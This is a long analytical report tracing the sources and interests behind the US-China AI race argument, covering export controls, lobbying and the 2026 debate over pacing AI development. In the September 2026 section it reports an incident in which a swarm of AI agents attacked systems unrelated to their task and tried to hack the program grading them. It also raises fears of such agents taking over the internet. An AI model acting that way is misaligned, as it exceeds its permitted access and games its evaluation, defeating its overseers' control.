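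*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which Chinese labs start short of chips. In mid-2026 the Communist Party grasps what AGI would mean, pools the country's AI research and computing, and later steals an American model. American officials then feel unable to slow down, even when they have reason to doubt that they control their own systems. In one ending they slow down anyway and things go well, while in the other they race and humanity dies out. Lindsay quotes a passage in which officials believe they must keep going or "catastrophically lose to China". The passage is a prediction of what officials would think, not evidence that China is racing or a recommendation to keep going.

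The table lists what each text offers about China.

| Text | On what China can do | On whether Beijing seeks AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Chip prices and quality, electricity, cases of theft, Chinese models that borrow American designs | A prediction that the Party will wake up |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Little, since the argument concerns autocracies in general | Nothing specific |
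| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | DeepSeek's published results and a report of its chip stock | Nothing specific |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | China's place in chip supply and its capacity for sabotage | A prediction about how any rival would respond |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | An estimate of China's share of world computing | A scenario in which the Party wakes up in 2026 |
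| Anthropic, May 2026 | Huawei's planned output, smuggling, distillation, use of DeepSeek models by the military | Tens of billions in state spending on AI and chips, and a drive to lead in AI |

The many observations in the middle column come from separate origins and support claim 1 well. The right-hand column contains no observation of a Chinese state programme to reach AGI first.

Claim 3, by contrast, has to be judged on its reasoning, no matter how many people repeat it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Aschenbrenner for the idea that the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world, alongside older works that include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. These sources offer arguments rather than data, because no country has yet gained such an advantage.

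### The call for a "Manhattan Project"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024, its leading recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the items they need, which would mean suppliers had to fill those orders first.

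The chapter behind the proposal, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), draws on a February 2024 hearing, talks with experts and public sources. Most of its AI findings are reassuring for Americans. The United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models. By one estimate, Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and the commission thought they were unlikely to catch up at scale with current technology.

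The chapter cites the State Council's 2017 plan and the AI+ Initiative as evidence of China's ambitions. It also cites more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014 and a target of raising national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. This evidence is real and comes from several separate sources, but it supports claim 1, not claim 2.

One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg of the Hill & Valley Forum, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report Helberg had just helped to issue and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. On the published evidence, the claim rests only on Helberg's assertion. Reuters printed the quotation without challenge, so later writers can cite a news agency for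 it.

Lovely also found technical mistakes. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and its definition of AGI covers both systems "as good as" people and systems that would surpass the best human minds at every task. Such mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft closely, but they are irrelevant to what Beijing is doing. They can help trace the argument, because a later report that repeated an unusual mistake would probably have copied it from this chapter.

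A reader objected to Lovely that China might have secretly decided to pursue AGI at any time since 2017, and that its old plans could not reveal this. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to produce evidence was itself informative. How informative it was depends on whether anyone looked for evidence. If the staff studied technology competition in general and the commissioners added the AGI proposal late, nobody may have searched for a Chinese AGI programme, and the lack of evidence would mean little. The commission's drafts and minutes could settle whether anyone did.

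*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews, lists the recommendation among growing calls for government involvement in AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which argues against racing, quotes it as a sign that a race narrative has taken hold. Both uses are fair, because the recommendation is good evidence of what some Americans in Washington wanted, but citing it as evidence of what China was doing would be a mistake.

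### What Altman is said to have told officials in 2017

According to one story, Sam Altman told American officials that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI. Whether he said this and whether it was true have to be traced separately. The Indian journalist Tasneem Kanchwala reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026) that Altman was seeking government money for OpenAI at the time.

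Kanchwala took this from the same New Yorker investigation that Transformer used. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, also discussed it with the law professor Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). The story therefore appears in several publications, but they all rely on one investigation, which depends on what people told the reporters about meetings nine years earlier. Notes taken at the time, or a second reporter with different sources, would make the evidence considerably stronger.

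Altman is the earliest known source for the claim about a Chinese project. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and no known observation supports the claim. Altman may have had a source he did not name. If he spoke after the State Council released its AI plan in July of that year, he may also have heard an inflated account of the plan.

At least one official dismissed Altman's claim as a sales pitch, and no public record shows that anyone passed it to the people who made policy later. The phrase "Manhattan Project" turned up again in 2024, but Americans have used it for large government projects of every kind, so its return doesn't prove that the race consensus began with Altman's claim.

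### Popular texts and official decisions

*Situational Awareness* was popular. Within weeks, Axios summarized it in ten points in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Ivanka Trump shared the essay online, and a commenter in the forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* thought this might have mattered more than the commission's proposal. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a government superintelligence project into the mainstream. All of this is evidence that people read the essay, but officials who read it may well have disagreed with it.

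In May 2025, for example, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government would pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. *AI 2027* was meant to show readers the danger of that reasoning, but Vance still gave the standard argument against slowing down after reading it (claim 5).

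Proving that a text influenced a decision takes the same evidence as proving that a colleague did, though a memo citing the text would also count. The USCC's proposal is the most likely case of such influence, since the February hearing came before Aschenbrenner's essay and the proposal came five months after it. That order is compatible with influence, but people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and Helberg could have picked up the idea there.

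Dates can also rule out influence. The 2021 commission called for victory over China in AI, and the Biden administration imposed its chip controls in October 2022, before any of these texts appeared. Aschenbrenner praised the controls as prescient. His essay and Amodei's may have given officials better arguments for the policy or tied it more closely to AGI, but they cannot have started it. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, four months before Anthropic's paper recommended closing that loophole.

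### Where tracing misleads

An official who has read intercepted messages from Beijing cannot cite them, so a well-founded statement may look like a bare assertion. Secrecy can also hide evidence against a claim. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. An investigator without a security clearance can still ask former officials whether secret material changed their minds about China's aims, and in which direction, without asking what it was.

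A shared source may still be reliable. Anthropic's figures for Huawei's computing output all come from one analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans. It is more useful to check that analysis's method, in particular whether Huawei could produce more than its plans suggest, than to count how many speakers quote the figures.

The sources an author cites for a view may not be what persuaded them of it. Someone who became convinced over dinner with a Chinese engineer might later cite a think-tank report because it looked more respectable, and tracing citations would then lead only to the report. Interviews are the only way to uncover such influences, but people misremember why they changed their minds.

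The choice of starting texts also affects the result. The texts here are well-known works in English by people in America, and a search that began with Chinese procurement records or speeches might find evidence that none of them used. Claims that China is not racing also need to be traced to their sources. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) presents China's strategy as one of long-term development. If such claims rest mainly on plans that Beijing chose to publish, they show what the government wanted others to read, and it may intend to do more than that.

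## Checking who gains from the race argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after he published *Situational Awareness*, and gave it the same name. According to Transformer, the fund manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would all gain from the build-out he recommended. Since the essay came first, he may have bet on what he already believed, but he now has a financial reason not to change his mind.

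The race consensus as a whole may have spread because it benefited the people who spread it. To test this, an investigator needs to know what each speaker wanted, what they said about China, and whether their statements changed when their interests did.

### How companies have used China since 2017

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, traces how the American technology industry used the race argument from 2017 to 2025. Transformer based much of its article on this paper. The paper compares what companies said about China in advertisements, policy papers and hearings with the policies they wanted. It finds that the premise stayed much the same while the requests varied, from chip controls to military contracts to lighter regulation.

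In 2016, for example, Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while he was courting the Chinese government. Two years later, when senators questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned them of a strategic threat from Chinese technology companies. His notes for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen those companies. His statements about China changed with Facebook's needs, although China had also published its national AI plan in the meantime.

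Defence suppliers wanted contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These sums show that suppliers had a motive to promote the race argument, but not that talk of China won the contracts. The Pentagon may not have needed persuading, since the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was already citing China's ambitions in 2019 when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

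The main weakness of this kind of history is that it collects only cases in which companies invoked China. It would be more convincing if it also covered companies that could have gained from invoking China and did not, and people with nothing to sell who made the same argument. There is some evidence of this second group. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials were blunter about China in background conversations than in public, and that they calculated every move to keep it from winning. Officials who were only repeating an industry slogan would have had little reason to press it harder in private.

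Companies can also influence what officials believe without anyone being insincere. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed a Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Senators who learned about AI mainly from these witnesses could have formed honest beliefs that suited the companies.

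### China as a reason not to regulate

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the argument against regulation the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country should give up safety oversight now to secure a lead, and tidy up later. It depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri rejects:

1. A lead won by moving fast will last. Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.
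2. Regulation slows companies down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research he cites for this concerns environmental law.
3. The extra speed improves security by more than the missing safeguards harm it. Abiri expects the reverse, because the same haste would spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Abiri concludes that the race argument persists because it serves powerful interests. His quotations from companies and politicians show that it is useful to them. But a weak argument can be popular for other reasons, including groupthink, so its weakness does not prove that these interests sustain it. Abiri also finds a similar trade-off in Beijing, and American lobbying can hardly explain why regulators there dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023.

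The campaign against California's SB 1047 fits the interest explanation well. Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for the website warning that the bill would help China, invests in AI companies and had reason to oppose the bill's safety tests anyway. OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan also fits well. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in it, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. A reader can check whether any of the proposals in such a document would cost the company money. If none would, the company might have made the same requests without believing that China was racing.

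The fight over state AI laws shows the limits of this sort of promotion. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026) quotes a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China, along with advertisements that made much the same claim. The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran its own advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. Google had asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Congress did not enact the moratorium, even though leading members of both parties said that America had to beat China.

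The companies have since spent more on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also launched two super PACs. This money could explain why a candidate repeats the race argument, but only if the candidate started making it after the money arrived.

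### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in front of invited technology executives. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe the leaked draft as about as mild as such an order could be. Most of it directed the government to strengthen its own cyber defences. It also explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary process for testing models before release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this process would have started at least 90 days before release.

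The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, with some executives already on their way. David Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk publicly denied pressing the administration to shelve the order, PYMNTS reports. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

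Zuckerberg and Musk both run companies that build advanced models, so self-interest is an obvious explanation, but OpenAI builds them too and supported the order, according to a Semafor source. Semafor's sources also said the lobbying worked because some White House officials already favoured faster development. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he may have cited China to justify a decision he made for another reason. Sacks may well have been sincere, since Fortune (2026) describes him as seeing a potentially existential race with China.

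The dispute was over claim 5, that slowing down means losing, rather than over whether there was a race. The draft itself opened with a line about American leadership in AI. David Edelman cited estimates that put the American lead at three to eighteen months, so a 90-day wait could use up anywhere from a sixth of the lead to all of it. Even that overstates the loss, because a company can keep developing its next model while the government tests the last one.

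Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. The objectors failed to stop the order, but the review became much shorter. Drafts and messages from those twelve days would show who asked for the change and whether they mentioned China.

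Sacks had reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary system could become a licensing system. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. If that description is fair, Sacks's warning was right, whatever his motives.

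### Selling chips to win, or withholding them

The dispute over chip sales is a better test, because companies with opposite interests start from the same premise. Nvidia, which earns money when Chinese companies buy its chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use those chips, and it says America wins by withholding them. Both positions match the companies' financial interests.

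Statements like these carry little information. To use invented numbers, suppose Nvidia would call the controls misguided 95 per cent of the time if they were, and 90 per cent of the time if they were not. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the controls were misguided should move only to about 51 per cent on hearing Nvidia's view. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves much more weight. Suppose a company that profits from the controls would call them misguided 30 per cent of the time if they were, and 5 per cent of the time if they were not. Hearing that company criticise them should move the same person from 50 to about 86 per cent.

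Sacks's argument is harder to match to his financial interests. He argues that Chinese AI should run on American chips because otherwise China will build its own. Transformer lists him as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Meta, Amazon and xAI buy advanced chips in large quantities, so sales to China could leave them with fewer chips and stronger competitors. If he still held those investments when he made the argument, they do not explain it, though they would better explain his opposition to the May order.

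People outside the industry give each side some support. The Kent Clark Center, which polls academic economists, asked whether the controls would substantially raise China's presence in the chip industry over ten years. Weighted by the economists' confidence, 63 per cent agreed, 33 per cent were uncertain and 4 per cent disagreed. The majority view is close to what Sacks fears. But Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale, one of the economists polled, said her own research had convinced her that past controls and investment restrictions had slowed China down, which is what Anthropic wants them to do. Controls may have slowed China so far and still strengthen its chip industry over ten years.

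Policy has moved towards Nvidia's position. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. An analysis in Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift partly to American technology executives who had earned as much as they could under the controls and were looking for markets abroad. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. China has placed its own restrictions on Nvidia's chips, which the economist David Autor takes as proof that China has decided to end its dependence on them. That makes Sacks's plan to keep China dependent harder to carry out, though he could answer that the controls drove China to seek independence.

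Officials loosened the controls but kept talking about winning. Commercial interest may therefore have more influence than belief in the race on which policy the race is used to justify.

### Positions that move when the money moves

A motive is a reason to check a claim against other evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or that the speaker doubts it. A roofer who reports a leak earns money if the homeowner believes it, and the roof may still leak. The same goes for critics of the race. Abiri teaches at Peking University, but that doesn't affect whether the gap between American and Chinese models closed.

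Changes over time are more revealing. If interest explains a position, the position should shift soon after the interest does, while someone influenced by groupthink should keep the belief even when it goes against their interests. An investigator can list the dates when a person changed jobs, won a contract or lost a market, predict what they would say after each, and only then look up what they said. Nvidia may offer such a test. If China permanently barred the company from its market, Nvidia would have much less to gain from looser American rules, and an investigator could check whether it still argued that selling chips wins the race.

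The events of September 2026 provide a partial test. Amodei, who had told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, now said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. Sam Altman and Musk agreed, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. We would not expect a company to ask for restraint if it used China only as an excuse to avoid it. However, if Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is right, the request had a commercial motive, and Amodei did also want an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Stronger evidence would be a company slowing down to its own disadvantage while its rivals kept going.

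Trump replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. By then the heads of three leading labs were asking him for the opposite of what the industry had usually wanted. Their companies may have helped spread the race argument, but he no longer needed them to make it. This suggests that the belief can persist even when it no longer serves some of its early promoters. It does not rule out lobbying, because other companies still gained from rapid development.

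Officials also have an interest in winning votes. In *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, Rowe (2026) reports that the White House called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang after the midterm elections in November, and links the decision to voters' hostility to AI. If officials talk about the race mainly to please donors, they are likely to talk about it less as their association with the industry starts to lose them votes. Officials who sincerely believe in the race are likely to keep making the argument, though they might appear with fewer executives.

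## Judging the agreement between AI safety advocates and China hawks

AI safety advocates and China hawks both support export controls on AI chips, but for different reasons. The safety advocates fear that people will lose control of very capable systems or use them to cause a catastrophe, while the hawks fear that China will overtake the United States. An official who hears both groups ask for the same policy may take their agreement as a sign that the policy is right.

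The strength of the agreement between safety advocates and China hawks as evidence depends on their reasons. Suppose a doctor and a neighbour both ask a town council to close a bar, the doctor because patients drink too much and the neighbour because of the noise. The council has two reasons to close it, and if one turns out to be wrong, the other remains. But the doctor's request is not evidence that the bar is noisy. Similarly, a safety advocate's support for chip controls is not evidence that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first (claim 2), unless the advocate has looked into that question.

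Two reasons also provide less support for the controls if they rest on the same premise. Suppose, for illustration, that each camp's reason has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and that either reason, if sound, would justify the controls. If the reasons are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one is sound. If both depend entirely on claim 3, that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

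### Two routes to export controls

Safety advocates who support the chip controls argue, as Aschenbrenner did, that a country has time to be careful only if it is well ahead. If American labs are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs carry on as before, the Chinese labs catch up after 24 months. In that time the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress, so they gain 12 extra months for safety work. A different slowdown changes how soon the lead runs out, but the extra time still equals the original lead. But if chip controls also slow the Chinese labs to 80 per cent of their former speed while the Americans work at half speed, the lead lasts 40 months and the extra time grows to 20 months.

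This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Chinese labs that learn by copying American models would slow down when American labs did, and the American lead would last longer. If Chinese labs stole a finished model, most of that lead would disappear at once.

Another part of the safety case is that a slowdown is easier to agree on with fewer competitors. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that DeepSeek had added one Chinese company to the list. Washington could order all the American companies to slow down at once, but slowing a Chinese company as well would involve a second government, and each government would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word.

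China hawks need fewer assumptions to support export controls on chips. Feith (2026), of the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government willing to mobilise them, but that computing power will probably decide the competition. He said China's best chips are falling further behind, partly because of the controls. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel that selling China cutting-edge chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race. On this argument, if chips make a rival's army stronger, that is reason enough to withhold them, even if AI is not dangerous in itself and AGI is not near.

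Safety advocates want a lead over China so that the United States has room to develop AI more cautiously, while China hawks want to keep the lead. The two groups can work together for years without noticing this difference, as long as nobody proposes slowing down.

### Where the two camps met

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) start from the agreement in both parties that the United States must lead in AI to preserve its security. They see a chance for the new administration to establish "a historic advantage" for the free world, and they call for strong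 export controls. In June, Clark (2025), another Anthropic co-founder, asked Congress to strengthen the controls and to restrict exports of certain model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

Tarun Chhabra's Senate testimony of December 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, is the clearest case of a safety-minded company making the hawk's argument. Chhabra (2025) said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably produced a hundred times as many. He asked how America could keep China behind "for as long as possible". He wanted "as large of a lead as possible", the words Jake Sullivan had used in 2022, when Chhabra worked for him. He did not argue anywhere in the testimony that a lead would give American labs time to be careful.

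Safety came up mainly as a criticism of Chinese companies. Chhabra said that leading Chinese labs do not usually publish tests for misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend). He proposed voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, which he expected to make allies prefer American models. As evidence of Beijing's ambitions, he cited an April 2025 Politburo session where Xi Jinping committed the Party to leadership in AI and admitted shortcomings in key technologies. This supports the claim that China is a serious competitor (claim 1), but a country could lead in AI without reaching AGI first.

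Witnesses choose arguments that suit their audience, so Chhabra's testimony doesn't show that Anthropic had given up the safety argument. Anthropic used that argument in its policy paper five months later. But senators who heard Chhabra and Feith heard much the same argument twice, so they had no reason to treat Anthropic's support as separate confirmation.

It is harder to say whether the two camps were ever independent. The hawks' case for restricting China's access to technology is certainly older than the present argument about AGI. Trump's first administration cut off Huawei and persuaded the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines, and neither step depended on a theory of superintelligence. On the safety side, The Cairo Review says that a concern in 2021 and 2022 with the misuse of advanced AI in general "morphed into a focus on China in particular". If so, some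 people in government came to support the China controls partly because they worried about safety. But Jason Matheny had already asked Congress for controls on chipmaking equipment in 2020. He and Chhabra both moved between security policy and institutions funded by safety-minded donors, so it is not clear which camp they belong to.

An investigator could look for the earliest dated memos in which safety researchers recommended chip controls, and check whether, before they began working with hawks, the researchers argued that controls would give extra time for caution. By 2025 the two camps were writing articles together and hiring one another's people, so later statements that give the same reason should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

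### Objections from people who share the safety worry

Some people who fear advanced AI think the controls make it more dangerous. They argue that Chinese leaders can see from the controls that America considers AI important enough to try to withhold, and so have a reason to build their own chips and join a race they might otherwise have stayed out of. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, wants the two countries to slow down together. Superville and Tang (2026) of the Associated Press quote him as saying that otherwise "we risk running the same race with China". Chhabra answered critics of the controls by asking where the competition would stand without them. That is a reasonable question about computing power, but it does not address how the controls have affected Beijing's intentions.

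A related objection is that a large lead could provoke an attack. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. The calculation of extra time assumes that the country behind only tries to catch up. If a longer lead makes China more likely to use force, the extra months could be more dangerous than rushing would have been.

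Amodei replies that a Chinese lead would be worse. In his September 2026 essay, quoted by Bauschard, he writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they would put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety advocates write, disputes the second point, arguing that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. The objection is fair when a threat is inferred from the form of government alone, but someone who expects China to attack Taiwan will probably base that on its military preparations and its statements about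 the island.

Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's reasoning. He fears that AI will escape human control when he writes about safety, but assumes that it will obey whoever owns it when he writes about China. If both countries' systems might escape, how carefully people build them matters more than who builds them first. Amodei can answer that he expects American labs to be more careful. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the published tests that Chhabra mentioned show what labs disclose, and a lab can test without publishing.

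Finally, the controls may prevent the cooperation with China that safety requires. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so America should threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both sides. This works only if Washington is willing to relax the pressure once China agrees. China has little reason to sign if Washington intends to keep the controls for as long as possible, as Chhabra advised.

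### The argument over pacing, July to December 2026

In July 2026 employees of the frontier labs issued a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which nearly 1,400 of them had signed by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). The statement called for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which would include ways for companies to prove that they were keeping their promises. Singer notes that the science of verifying such promises is still young. Someone who thought that slowing down meant losing to China (claim 5) could have signed, because the statement asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown.

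Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. He cited the speed at which AI was improving itself and an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He said he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Now, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

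In his three-step plan, each lab first gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, then companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He also relied on the safety argument for a lead, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. He asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and close off remote access to data centres abroad, in effect to extend the American lead that would make slowing down possible.

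Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined Altman and Musk in endorsing the call, two days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke against slowing down. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons.

Trump replied that winning would help with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". But he also wanted "some guardrails", and proposed bringing the industry's leaders together. David Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. His complaint seems to have been about government control of the pace,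 because if he thought any American slowdown would hand victory to China, he should have objected to a voluntary one too.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is harder to classify. On 8 September he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In his essay, Amodei explicitly agreed with him about the danger of a Chinese lead. A week later Bessent told Congress that America needed more open-source AI to compete, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). This is close to the opposite of what Clark had asked for, because anyone, including a Chinese lab, can download an open model. In October Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business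 Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, although Trump rejected the essay's main proposal. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, one of the researchers it interviewed, said that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while he openly tries to widen the American lead. Critics of export controls had predicted this sort of response, but it is only moderate evidence for their view, because Beijing would probably have condemned a request for tighter chip controls whatever else the essay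 proposed. Leicht and Singer think China's position may change if its own companies see dangerous behaviour in their models.

The two governments still kept talking. At a summit in Beijing in May, they had agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks. There was a hawkish argument for such talks. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued that they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two sides held what the Chinese commerce ministry described as their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations. During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents.

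The American name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not show that either government expects machines far beyond human ability. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on the new term, but the Chinese government's text still uses "AI". In both texts, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, which is far less than an agreement on speed. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun.

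Beijing agreed to all this while export controls were in force, which counts against the view that controls make cooperation impossible. But the Trump administration had already loosened the controls to let Nvidia sell H20 and H200 chips to China, so the talks do not show whether China would cooperate under the much stricter controls that Amodei and Chhabra want.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, praised the incident channel and repeated that America should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", a phrase Alperovitch had also used in April. Amodei called halting AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he proposed a law that would require outside testing and limit how fast companies could use new models to build better ones. He noted that a White House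 accord had recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so the administration had accepted part of his plan while rejecting the slowdown.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed a training run. A delay like this is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that it sets the company back. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continued in the meantime. Amodei also proposed a legal requirement that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research. Lifland and his colleagues expect that this would delay full automation of that research by about two months.

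The table shows which of the five claims each party kept in this debate.

| Party | Kept | Dropped, qualified or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | China is a serious competitor (1), a Chinese lead could bring military dominance (3), deny it chips (4) | No longer wants maximum speed (4); thinks slowing means losing only beyond the size of the lead (5) |
| Altman and Musk | Their reported endorsements were about safety, not China | Slowing means losing (5) |
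| Trump | Claim 1, "whoever wins AI wins" (a loose form of 3), speed up (4), slowing means losing (5) | Strict denial of chips (4) |
| Johnson | Claim 1, and claim 5 for a moratorium or hasty regulation | Accepts some guardrails |
| Bessent | Claim 1, and something close to claim 3 | Accepts safe development and more cooperation with China |
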